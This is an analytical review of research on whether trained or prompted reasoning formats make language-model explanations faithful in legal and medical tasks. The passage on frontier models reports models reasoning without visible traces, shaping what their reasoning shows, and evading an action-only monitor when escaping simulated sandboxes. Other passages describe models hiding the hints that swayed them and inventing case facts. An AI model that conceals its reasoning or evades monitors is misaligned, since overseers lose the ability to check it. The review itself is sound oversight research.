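Training greatly increased disclosure. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Hase and Potts report gains of 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions on their score, which penalises false admissions. On one set, the simulator detected 12% of real influences before training and 87% after, while false alarms stayed below 3%. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and says she doesn't think so. The trained model first argues that it was inconsiderate, then states that it will adjust its response to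 her view, and answers that it wasn't wrong. Before training, its trace included her opinion but no statement that the opinion had decided the answer.

They also tested whether instructions alone would work, which is the closest their study comes to imposing a format. They gave Qwen3-235B-A22B four prompts. One told it to reason from general principles that would carry over to other questions, much as a lawyer using IRAC states the rule before applying it. The others asked for an exhaustive account, defined faithfulness, or described the test the model would face. Describing the test worked best, raising the score by 11.1 points, so asking for general principles raised it by no more than that. Training raised it by 35.9 points. A model can evidently follow an instruction to reason from principles and still leave out the cue that changed its answer.

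The gains were much smaller when the question was altered without adding a cue, for example by asking about a different entity or changing "most" to "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points on these questions, and on two of the four sets the improvement came from the model's answers, not its traces. Training also helped little with cues against an option, raising Qwen's score from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one.

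In another variation, the researchers put the cue only in the second question, so the model had to describe in advance how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen, and could only guess which cue to discuss. Designers of deliberation formats face the same problem. They can add a heading for outside opinions once they know that opinions are a risk, but no list of headings covers every influence that might matter.

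Disclosing a cue and explaining decisions in general are different abilities, and training can change one without the other. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models to write shorter traces. In 11 of 15 settings, the traces became less useful for predicting the model's answers to similar cases. The models still disclosed influences at about the same rate, except where training had shortened the traces very heavily.

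The loss occurred mainly because the answers became less consistent. The original Olmo3-7B, for instance, predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else. After one kind of training, it predicted diabetes for about half the patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of those with normal levels. Its traces for patients with slightly raised glucose still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed it. A required section for risk factors would have looked equally complete before and after training.

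### Reasoning that frontier models do not write down

Most of these experiments used fairly small open-weight models. The strongest models can do more of a problem without writing anything, so they can more easily bypass the written sections. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that had access only to their actions.

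An OpenAI study from November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* by Wang and colleagues, found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, before developers teach it any deliberation format. Later SFT on four headings doesn't remove the ability. Developers are unlikely to give up better pretraining, because it also makes models more capable.

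If Lanham and colleagues are right that a model relies on its trace when it can't do the task without one, then as models improve, there will be fewer questions on which the required sections must determine the answer. A small model may need to write "29 May plus three days is 1 June" before it can count the days. A frontier model could probably work out that the notice was late before it wrote the first heading. Its four sections might then be entirely accurate, but replacing "1 June" with "31 May" would not change the conclusion.

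Those sections would not mislead a reader if the model had made the same calculation internally, but they would read the same if it had followed the solicitor. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the less a complete and correct form shows about how it reached the answer.

If a model can control what its written reasoning shows, its compliance with a format is also weaker evidence that the written sections determine its answer. A small model may fill in a grounding section partly because it needs the text, but a model that can write any kind of reasoning on request can fill in any template, so a completed template shows little beyond that ability. Written reasoning is still useful for oversight. The UK AI Security Institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace it, and its sandbox tests show why monitoring actions alone isn't enough.

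A developer who needs the sections to determine the answer has to restrict what the model can use when it writes the conclusion. The simplest way is to give a fresh copy of the model only the completed sections, without the original question. The solicitor's line then can't influence the conclusion directly, though it may already have influenced the arguments. This lowers accuracy when the sections leave something out, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues found when they had a model answer subquestions in separate contexts.

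The same step can serve as a test. If the model writes "late" with the question in its input, but a fresh copy that sees only the sections writes "in time", then either something outside the sections contributed to the first answer or the answer varies by chance, which repeated runs would reveal. If both write "late", the sections are enough to support the answer, but the model may still have reached it another way. To check this, the auditor would have to remove the solicitor's line from the question, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

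## Do the gains hold in law?

Law is a good field for testing fixed formats because lawyers already write to templates such as IRAC, published judgments provide examples to learn from, and a program can check some of a model's conclusions, such as the charge it names. Researchers have trained models on several legal templates, and most report better answers. But many of them compare the trained model with an untrained one, which doesn't separate the effect of the template from the effect of everything else the model learned.

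### The same explanations, raw and rewritten

*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025) compares training on two sets of legal explanations that differ in little except form. The researchers collected 1,514 practice questions for the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam, each with an informal explanation of the right answer, and used Llama 3 70B to rewrite the explanations under the IRAC headings. They then fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on either the raw or the rewritten explanations.

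Llama 3 reached similar ranges of accuracy with both versions, but its accuracy changed more steadily with the number of training examples when it was trained on the IRAC version. A fitted curve explained 84% of the variation for that version and 25% for the raw one. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the structure improves performance, but this statistic measures how closely the results follow a trend, not how accurate the model is. Llama 2 learned equally well from both versions, which the researchers attribute to its limited capacity.

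Much of Llama 3's gain from fine-tuning may have come from learning to give readable answers. Before training, about 30% of its responses were malformed and its average accuracy was 35.8%. If malformed responses counted as wrong, it got about 51% of the readable ones right. After training on 20 examples from each of seven legal fields, fewer than 5% of its responses were malformed and its accuracy was 52.5%. Training on 225 examples per field did not raise accuracy further.

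The study graded only the chosen option, so it measured accuracy and not whether the IRAC explanations were grounded, consistent or faithful. In some set-ups, the model had to choose an option before explaining the choice, so the explanation could not have affected the answer.

### Adding reinforcement learning

*Unlocking LLM Legal Reasoning with IRAC-Constrained Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a larger benefit. Its method, IRAC-R1, applies SFT on IRAC traces from a stronger model, then reinforcement learning that includes a reward for the structure. On Bar Exam QA, accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 47.9% to 58.1%, and reached 61.5% when the model also received the governing passage of law.

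The paper attributes the gain to IRAC rather than to chain-of-thought reasoning in general. That comparison matters more than the 10.2-point rise, because the rise is measured against a model that had neither learned from the stronger model's traces nor gone through reinforcement learning. The comparison still measures accuracy, not faithfulness. The paper also suggests that retrieval is the main bottleneck for systems that look up the law, but in these results supplying the right passage added only 3.4 points and left 38.5% of answers wrong.

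*An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the legal syllogism instead. The major premise states the law, the minor premise states the facts, and the conclusion applies the law to the facts. In the tenant's case, the major premise would be clause 14, the minor premise that she posted the letter on 29 May, and the conclusion that the notice was late.

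Their system, SyLeR, retrieves one statute and three earlier cases for each question. For SFT, GPT-4o wrote ten syllogisms per question with the reference answer in view. Reinforcement learning then used this reward:

r = 0 if the output is not a syllogism, and otherwise

r = ½ × sim(major premise, statute) + ½ × average sim(major premise, earlier case) + sim(minor premise, question) + overlap(conclusion, reference answer)

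Here sim measures how close two texts are in meaning (1 if they are identical), and overlap rises with the number of words and phrases they share. An answer in a broken format therefore earns nothing, even if it is right.

The first three terms roughly check that the premises are grounded in their sources. But a minor premise that copies the whole question gets the maximum score, even if the copied facts are irrelevant. The last term has a worse weakness, because it barely distinguishes "the notice was late" from "the notice was not late", which share almost all their words. No term checks that the conclusion follows from the premises.

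Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on questions from China's legal qualification exam and questions that members of the public had asked lawyers. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Exam questions | Public's questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on free-form reasoning | 27.09 | 17.48 |
| SFT on syllogisms | 27.18 | 19.00 |
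| SFT on syllogisms, then reward for the conclusion | 27.52 | 19.76 |
| SFT on syllogisms, then reward for premises and conclusion | 29.56 | 21.11 |

On the exam questions, SFT on syllogisms did no better than SFT on free-form reasoning. It did better on the public's questions, perhaps partly because SyLeR's case retrieval links each case to a statute. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came with the premise rewards, as one would expect if checking content helps more than requiring headings. However, on a measure of similarity in meaning, the premise rewards added only 0.13 points on the public's questions, while the conclusion reward added 1.01.

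Human raters scored SyLeR higher than free-form SFT by 0.24 points out of 5 for correctness, 0.54 for explainability and 0.49 for trustworthiness. The syllogism thus raised their trust in the answers about twice as much as their rating of correctness. These ratings measure plausibility, and overlap with a reference answer is a rough measure of accuracy, but neither tests faithfulness.

### Four linked steps in criminal cases

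The most detailed legal training method is Juris Policy Optimization, which Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *JPO*. It trains a model to predict the outcome of Chinese criminal cases in four steps: extracting the key facts, identifying the applicable articles of criminal law, determining the charge and predicting the sentence. The model then repeats the articles, charge and sentence in a machine-readable answer block.

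In one sample case, a man pushed his neighbour during an argument over drainage pipes and broke the neighbour's leg. The court applied Article 234, convicted him of intentional injury and sentenced him to 12 months. The model got the article and the charge right but predicted 10 months.

SFT used about 240,000 cases with four-step reasoning from Qwen2.5-72B. The reward for reinforcement learning was

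R = 0.75 × R_legal + 0.0625 × R_structure + 0.1875 × R_consistency

R_legal covers the format and the correctness of the articles, charge and sentence. A sentence earns partial credit according to its relative error, so 10 months instead of 12 scores e^(−3 × 2/12), or about 0.61. R_structure rewards each of the four steps for being present and long enough. R_consistency is the average of three scores:

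- Facts to articles: the probability that a simple statistical classifier gives to the predicted articles, based on the facts of the case.
- Articles to charge: a score from a table that gives each pair 2 if the article directly governs the charge, 1 if it is indirectly relevant and 0 otherwise. The program divides by 2, so a direct match scores 1.
- Charge to sentence: how likely the predicted sentence is for that charge in the training data, relative to the likeliest sentence.

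Kang and colleagues call this cross-step consistency, but the program only compares the parts of the predicted outcome in the answer block with each other and with the case. As the formulas stand, none of the three scores depends on what the model wrote in its four steps. The model could discuss theft in its statutory analysis and still get full marks for consistency if its answer block gave Article 234 and intentional injury.

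The drainage case shows what a consistency reward can miss. The model's stated reasons for a lighter sentence are that the defendant surrendered voluntarily and confessed, but neither the printed case description nor the model's list of facts mentions a surrender. The reward does not penalize this invented fact because the trace has all four steps, its article fits its charge and its sentence is plausible.

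The SFT examples may have taught the model to do this. Qwen2.5-72B had access to each case's outcome when it wrote them, so it could have supplied a mitigating fact to explain a short sentence. Yan and colleagues designed their summaries to avoid a similar problem, in which examples contain details missing from the model's input.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that were correct with the share of correct labels that the model found. Generic reinforcement learning rewarded only the outcome.

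| Training | Articles (F1) | Charge (F1) | Sentence score | All four steps present | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.391 | 0.895 | 0.622 |
| SFT, then generic reinforcement learning | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.454 | 0.911 | 0.678 |
| Full method | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 | 0.967 | 0.791 |
| Full method without R_structure | 0.916 | 0.909 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.755 |
| Full method without R_consistency | 0.918 | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.958 | 0.682 |

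Removing the structure reward mainly made the model leave out steps and reduced its accuracy only slightly. Giving the three rewards equal weight was worse, lowering the sentence score to 0.494. Removing the consistency reward hurt sentencing most, probably because the charge-to-sentence score draws the model towards the usual sentence for each charge, which is a good guess when the model is unsure. Removing that score alone lowered the sentence score to 0.497, more than removing either of the others did. But the usual sentence is a poor guide in unusual cases, where the reasons for departing from it matter most.

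Outcome-only training raised consistency in law but lowered it in the chess experiments of Kim and colleagues, which measured consistency differently. The chess measure compared the final move with figures in the trace, which the outcome reward did not score. The legal measure compares parts of the answer, all of which the outcome reward already trains.

Kang and colleagues also tested free-form reasoning in the same pipeline with Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 0.921 for articles, 0.907 for the charge and 0.503 for the sentence, compared with 0.937, 0.928 and 0.551 for the four steps. Two other structured formats scored in between. This is good evidence that a trained format can beat free-form reasoning in law, though the gains on articles and charges were small. The researchers adapted the rewards to each format, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the format from that of its rewards.

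Three legal experts provided better evidence about the traces by judging each step in 800 cases without knowing which model had written it. They rated 88% of the fact steps and 70% of the sentencing steps satisfactory after the full method, compared with 71% and 47% after SFT. The experts could check the steps against the case, so their ratings give evidence of soundness and grounding as well as plausibility.

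The order of the steps also suits some cases better than others. When the researchers tested the 7B model on cases with several defendants, its charge score fell from 0.928 to 0.724, though it still did better than the SFT model. It had trained only on cases with a single defendant, and none of its four steps is for working out which defendant did what.

### Letting the model organise its own reasoning

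Results from a Chinese benchmark suggest that a lawyer's template may not always be the best guide. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built MSLR from official legal documents and divided the reasoning in them according to IRAC. The models they tested performed only moderately. Prompts that the models generated for themselves improved the coherence and quality of their reasoning more than prompts that people designed, even though the benchmark uses IRAC as its model of expert reasoning.

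The finding is about prompting, so it doesn't contradict the gains from training. A model may handle an imposed order badly until it has been trained on thousands of examples. The finding also doesn't show that models do best without structure, since a prompt that a model writes for itself may set out steps too. Yu and colleagues assessed the quality of the reasoning, which is closer to soundness and plausibility than to faithfulness.

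### Whether models use the law they have

A legal template requires the model to state a rule, but the model may not apply it. Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, tested how much small models benefit from having the statute in front of them. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 2,165 questions about Bangladeshi law, each accompanied by the relevant sections. They then set the models the country's 2022 and 2023 bar exams in Bangla and English, with and without sections that a search program had retrieved. A question counted as right only if the model answered it correctly in all three runs. Averaging the published scores over years, languages and search methods gives these percentages:

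| Model | Without statutes | With retrieved statutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, before training | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8B, after training | 10.5 | 18.6 |
| 2B, before training | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| 2B, after training | 12.8 | 20.4 |
| 4B, before training | 22.5 | 29.1 |
| 4B, after training | 18.0 | 28.3 |

The two smaller models gained almost nothing from the retrieved statutes before training, but afterward the same text raised their scores by about 8 points. Training did not improve the 4B model's score with the statutes. Its gain from them grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points only because its score without them fell.

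The strict scoring makes some of these changes look larger than they are. On the 2022 English exam with one search method, the smallest model went from 2 to 34 correct answers out of 100. When the scoring required only two correct runs out of three, it went from 32 to 53.

Mahadi and colleagues measured accuracy and used the gain from retrieval as a sign of grounding, but they point out that a correct option doesn't prove that the model relied on the statute. Their results also come from training on direct answers. They prepared a second version of the examples with IRAC reasoning, but those examples were much longer, and they couldn't finish training on them with the available hardware.

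In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) changed which law the question asked about but kept the facts the same. Suppose prison staff read a detainee's medical letters. The model is asked whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should often answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

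When prompted to name the authority they relied on, seven open-weight models named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of outputs. Their verdicts changed with the authority less often, at rates of 30.0% to 76.7% for human rights and US Supreme Court cases and 43.3% to 50.0% for confidentiality agreements. On one set of human rights cases, rewording the question changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, so some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the law.

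An unchanged verdict is not always a fault, because the same answer may be right for both authorities. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at 12 contract cases where the right answers differ. Verdicts changed in 50.0% to 66.7% of these. But the models were only 57.7% to 76.7% accurate on the contract test, and ordinary mistakes would also keep many verdicts the same. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its verdict changes with probability

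p² + (1 − p)²

because it must get both questions right or both wrong. For the accuracies reported, that gives 51% to 64%, almost the range they observed. The results show that naming an authority is weak evidence of applying it correctly. They don't show that the models ignored the authorities they named.

In another test, the researchers replaced the name of an earlier case with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone. At most 21.7% of answers changed. If anything, this is reassuring, since the text may have contained all the law the model needed. If so, changing the name should no more affect the answer than renumbering clause 14 in the tenant's lease.

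One of the seven models, Legal-Δ, was trained in legal reasoning with reinforcement learning. Its verdicts changed in 33.3% of cases in the privacy and torture comparison and in 70.0% of Supreme Court cases. Overall, it depended on the named authority no more than the general models did. Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct Legal-Δ from partial weights, and each test had about 30 cases, so the result is weak evidence about legal training in general.

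### Changing the facts or the reasoning

Kang and colleagues come closer than the other training studies to testing faithfulness. Their legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. They then checked whether the model's articles, charge or sentence changed as the law would require. The model made the required change in 43% of cases before training, 61% after SFT and 83% after the full method.

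They take this as evidence that the traces drive the predictions, but the edit was in the case description, not in the trace. A model that predicts the outcome directly from the facts and then writes four steps to match would also pass. The test does measure whether the model responds correctly to facts that matter, which is valuable in itself.

How the teacher model wrote the SFT examples had a large effect on this test. When the teacher could start from the known outcome and explain backwards, the final model responded correctly to only 60% of the edits. When the teacher was instructed to reason forwards from the facts, the final model responded correctly to 83%. The sentence score differed much less, at 0.522 and 0.551 respectively. Examples that share a template and lead to similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they teach the model to respond to the facts.

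*ALARB* (2025), a benchmark of Arabic legal cases, does alter the reasoning, but the court's rather than the model's. The researchers gave models the facts, the regulations and the court's steps, then removed up to six steps from the end, and errors rose as they removed more. A fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B performed better than GPT-4o once three or more steps were missing. The researchers regard this as skill in using partial reasoning, which is right as far as accuracy is concerned. By the logic of the alteration test, however, a verdict that stays the same when the last steps are removed depends less on those steps.

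A researcher would have to edit the model's own trace to test whether the verdict depends on it. In the drainage case, the researcher could replace Article 234 in the statutory analysis with an article on negligence and let the model continue. If the model's charge were still intentional injury, with no explanation for it, the analysis didn't determine the charge. None of these legal studies reports such a test, so their gains in accuracy and reasoning quality don't establish a gain in faithfulness.

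### What IRAC leaves out

Some legal scholars would object to the template itself. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tasks for language models, builds its categories around IRAC. It acknowledges that lawyers also use other kinds of reasoning and that IRAC draws heavily on American legal thought, though it finds that the categories extend easily to tasks about other countries' law.

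Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, go further, using IRAC to organise their discussion but denying that it describes how judges decide or ideally should decide. Its most obvious gap is that it has no step for establishing the facts, although much of a trial consists of weighing testimony, documents and forensic evidence. When the evidence is insufficient, the court must still decide, and rules on the burden of proof determine who loses.

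Suppose the landlord produces the tenant's envelope, postmarked 2 June, but the tenant insists that she posted it on 29 May. Clause 14 can't settle which date is right, so the court has to decide whom to believe or, if it can't, who had to prove the date. A model that fills in the issue, the rule, the application and the conclusion may assume one of the dates and reason correctly from there.

Adding a heading for facts, as Kang and colleagues do, is only a partial remedy. They took their case descriptions from the fact sections of published judgments, so the model mostly selects from an account someone else put together and doesn't have to decide whether a witness is lying.

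The fixed order can also be questioned. *LEGO* (2026), which combines legal retrieval with expert reasoning steps, argues that IRAC gives procedural guidance but doesn't capture how lawyers move between facts and rules, refining their reading of both until they can justify a conclusion. In the tenant's case, someone might count from the date on the letter, read clause 14, and then go back to find out how she sent the letter, because under that clause it matters whether she posted it.

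A trace that moves once from issue to conclusion has no place for that return to the facts. If the model did work back and forth, the trace makes its reasoning look tidier than it was, even if every sentence is true. A court may want that from a written judgment, which has to justify the decision. But an auditor who wants to know how the model reached its answer would also need to see the return to the facts.

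## Do the gains hold in medicine?

A medical rationale has to connect the patient's findings, the relevant evidence or guidelines, and a diagnosis or treatment. Suppose a patient has psychiatric symptoms, abnormal movements and rings around the edges of the corneas. According to medical references, copper deposits cause such rings in Wilson disease, so the metal building up in the patient's body is probably copper. A rationale could give this answer and still fail by leaving out the rings or citing a passage that doesn't mention them.

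Medical teachers have templates for such reasoning, as law teachers do. Teachers use one of them, IDEA, to grade students' admission notes on a summary of the case, the diagnoses that could explain it, the reasons for the preferred one and the alternatives. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) review such tools in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* and point out that the revised version of IDEA measures how well a note sets out the reasoning, not whether that reasoning led to the answer. Its users generally assume that a student's note meaningfully reflects the student's thinking, but that assumption has to be tested for a language model.

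### Rewarding the steps of evidence-based medicine

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) trained two small Qwen3 models to follow the five steps of evidence-based medicine: ask, acquire, appraise, apply and assess. At each turn, the model writes some reasoning, with no required headings, and then either searches a medical library or answers. A process reward scores the reasoning against yes-or-no criteria for the steps that apply at that point.

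| Step | When it counts | One of its criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | First turn | The trace picks out the findings that decide the answer |
| Acquire | Every search | The query keeps details that would change the answer, such as the patient's age group |
| Appraise | After a search has returned passages | Each cited claim matches its passage |
| Apply | After a search has returned passages | The trace explains why a passage fits this patient |
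| Assess | Final answer | The trace names a tempting first diagnosis, finds the clue against it and changes course |

The researchers wrote 26 criteria with clinicians. A language model then scored 300 sample traces, and an automatic procedure merged criteria that gave similar results, rewrote those that seldom applied and removed those that nearly every trace passed or failed. Fifteen remained, and a medical expert made the final edits. A criterion that every trace fails doesn't help distinguish good outputs from bad ones, so removing it makes sense for training. But the procedure could also remove an important criterion because models are uniformly bad at meeting it.

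Training used GRPO with eight attempts per question. The advantage of each step was

A = outcome advantage of the whole attempt + 0.05 × process advantage of the step

The process advantage compares a step with steps from other attempts at the same question that had similar evidence. The weight of 0.05 is small, but when all eight attempts are wrong, only the criteria affect training.

The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over seven medical tests, and the percentage of criteria met, averaged over the five steps.

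| Method | Right answers, 1.7B | Right answers, 4B | Criteria met, 1.7B | Criteria met, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching, no training | 38.6 | 52.5 | 32.0 | 35.1 |
| Outcome-only training | 41.0 | 56.5 | – | – |
| Process reward for the whole attempt | 41.5 | 56.8 | 40.0 | 42.2 |
| FaithMed, process reward for each step | 47.8 | 61.2 | 47.4 | 50.7 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as gains of 9% over searching without training, 5.8% over outcome-only training and 15.5% on the criteria. These are percentage points, averaged over the two models, and the relative gains are larger. FaithMed got 24% more answers right than the untrained 1.7B model and 17% more than the untrained 4B model. The paper's introduction gives the gain over outcome-only training as 10.8%, but the results don't support that figure, since the gains were 6.8 and 4.7 points, or 17% and 8% in relative terms.

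The smaller model scored higher than it did with outcome-only training on all seven tests. More than half of the 4B model's total improvement came from a single test of medical calculations, where its score rose from 39.0 to 56.5. Its score on a test of general health knowledge fell from 66.1 to 63.5.

The third row of the table shows the results of applying the same criteria to whole attempts. The models' scores on the criteria were 7 or 8 points higher than before training, but they got hardly more answers right than with outcome-only training. Zhang and colleagues explain that a reward for the whole attempt credits or blames an early search for what the model did with the evidence later. If so, much of FaithMed's advantage comes from applying rewards to the right part of an attempt, and a developer who copied only the criteria might improve scores on them with little other benefit.

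### Who scored the reasoning

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, assigned the process reward during training. It apparently also produced the final scores, since its ratings in a separate comparison of judges match the published results for the 4B model. The 15.5-point gain therefore mainly shows that the models learned to score well with the judge used to train them. A second Google model, Gemini-3-Flash, gave the traces an average score of 51%, against 50% from Flash-Lite. The two agreed on 80% of individual judgements, or 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That comparison seems to cover only the trained model's traces, so it doesn't show how large the gain would be under the second judge.

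A trace can meet several of the criteria by including a particular kind of phrase. The last criterion in the first table requires a trace to consider a wrong diagnosis and then reject it. A trace that goes straight to copper fails, but it could pass if the model added a passage considering and rejecting lead, even if that passage played no part in reaching the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims.

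Other criteria check substance, such as whether a cited passage supports the claim. In one printed example, the untrained model concludes that the metal is lead and cites a passage listing diseases that resemble Wilson disease. The passage doesn't support that conclusion, so the citation would fail this criterion.

*FaithMed* calls reasoning "faithful" when the evidence supports it, meaning that it is grounded. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) uses the word in much the same way, for a score of how far the retrieved evidence implies each sentence. Neither score depends on what led the model to its answer. The model might have recognised Wilson disease from the question alone and then searched for a passage to cite. A researcher could test this by replacing the passage on copper with one that attributes the rings to another metal and checking whether the answer changes.

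### Marked regions on a brain scan

In medical imaging, a model can ground its reasoning in specific regions of the image. *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained models to diagnose dementia from brain scans in a fixed sequence of steps. The model writes the coordinates of boxes around the relevant regions, describes what is visible there, grades it on a standard scale and gives a diagnosis of no, mild or moderate dementia. Three doctors spent about 2,100 hours in total preparing roughly 12,000 example images.

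The format improved accuracy. ExGra-Med, a medical model that reads images and text, got 49.4% of diagnoses right after SFT on diagnoses alone and 60.4% after SFT on all four steps. Four other models gained 2.9 to 13.5 points. However, the 1,542 test images come from only nine patients, so the figures could have been quite different with other patients.

Le-Duc and colleagues then replaced parts of ExGra-Med's trace with the doctors' versions. The model's own boxes were poor, overlapping the doctors' boxes by about 25% on average, but replacing them raised accuracy by only about 2 points. Replacing the descriptions as well raised accuracy to 99%. The diagnosis evidently depends heavily on the description, though some descriptions, such as one that begins "No atrophy", nearly state the diagnosis.

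The boxes had much less effect. The researchers report that the model names the anatomy but attends only weakly to the numerical coordinates, which leads to incomplete or invented descriptions. Accuracy was 73% when they marked the correct regions on the image, compared with 62% when they supplied the same regions as numbers. The locations were useful, but the model made little use of them as numbers, which the format required.

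A further experiment changed the boxes in the training examples:

| Training examples for ExGra-Med | Right diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Correct boxes, then the other steps | 60.4% |
| Boxes from other images, then the other steps | 55.4% |
| No boxes, only the other steps | 44.4% |
| Diagnosis only | 49.4% |

Le-Duc and colleagues conclude that accurate boxes are critical. The figures also support a less flattering reading. Including the box section was worth 16 points, and 11 of them remained when the boxes belonged to other images. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something in the section, whether or not it marks the right place. (Brain scans look alike, so a box from another patient may still land near the right region, and the shuffled boxes probably weren't useless.)

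To tie the text more closely to the image, the researchers added two terms to the training loss. One pulls the model's internal representation of the description towards the marked part of the image and away from the rest:

L = max(0, m + average similarity to unmarked parts − average similarity to marked parts)

The loss is zero once the marked parts are more similar than the others by the margin m. The other term pushes apart descriptions that belong to different diagnoses. Together they raised accuracy from 60.4% to 62.5%. This small gain may have come from the second term, which uses the correct diagnosis and does not use the boxes. The researchers do not report whether this version's descriptions rely more on the marked regions.

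In S-Chain, then, the model fills in a grounding section but may not base its answer on it. A doctor who sees a box around the hippocampus, a region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, will assume that the model based its diagnosis on that region. The direct test would be to move the box to an unrelated part of the scan and let the model continue. If the model still described a shrunken hippocampus and gave the same diagnosis, its diagnosis did not depend on where the box was.

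A model may even report findings that are no longer in the image. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) erased signs of disease from medical images and asked nine frontier models about them. The models still reported 41.1% to 61.6% of the erased findings. Training a 4B model on automatically built examples of this kind reduced its rate to 9.6%. According to the study, automatic erasure can leave some signs behind, so not every such report is a mistake.

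### Removing one finding at a time

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The prompt imposed a simple format of up to five steps, each with a reason and an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out the quoted passages in the question one at a time and asked again. They counted a step as causal if blanking out its quotation changed the answer.

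By this measure, only 10% of ChatGPT's steps, 12% of Claude's and 11% of Gemini's were causal. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models often justify their answers after the fact. But the procedure removes a patient finding from the question, not a step from the trace. It therefore tests whether the answer depends on the finding quoted in the step, and doesn't directly test whether the model needed to write the step.

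The larger problem is that a case description can repeat the information the researchers blank out. In the printed example, a baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin with silver hair, and unusual white blood cells, and the diagnosis is a rare immune disorder called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. The researchers blank out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says that the boy has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. The model still has the same information, so its answer should stay the same.

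Separate findings can also be redundant. Suppose any two of the boy's three findings are enough to identify the right option. Removing any one leaves the answer unchanged, so all three steps seem unused even though the model used every one. Multiple-choice questions make this more likely, because a model needs less information to choose among five diagnoses than to come up with one. Removing findings in combination, along with every repetition of them, would address this, and it is feasible because five steps allow only 31 combinations. Afolabi and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound because redundancy can hide steps the model used, though some answers may also have changed by chance when the models ran again.

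Removing steps lowered accuracy for all three models, from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT, 86% to 78% for Claude and 89% to 84% for Gemini, so the removed findings did help, as one would expect. The study claims, however, that removals helped more often than they hurt. For ChatGPT, a removal corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of right ones. But ChatGPT had answered only 8 of the 100 questions wrongly, so over all the questions, removals spoiled about 4.6% of answers and corrected about 2.5%. The imbalance was greater for Claude and Gemini.

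The same study's hint test gives clearer evidence of unfaithful reasoning. When the prompt added a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in 51% of Claude's explanations and in none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's. The search may have missed subtle acknowledgements, and the prompt limited the reasoning to a few sentences. Even so, an explanation that omits such an influential hint is of little use to a doctor.

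### Editing the question and editing the trace

Two later studies made more specific edits and reached opposite conclusions. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) changed a clinical detail in the question, such as the patient's age, a negation or the severity of a condition. When "acute mountain sickness" was changed to "chronic mountain sickness", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across 11 open-weight models, the reasoning trace did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

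Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the unchanged answers are mostly not a fault. Failing to mention the change is an error when the trace states the old fact, as with mountain sickness, but a trace may reasonably leave out a new age that makes no difference. Xu and colleagues also damaged the traces and found that accuracy hardly changed, but the models could still see the question and may have solved it again.

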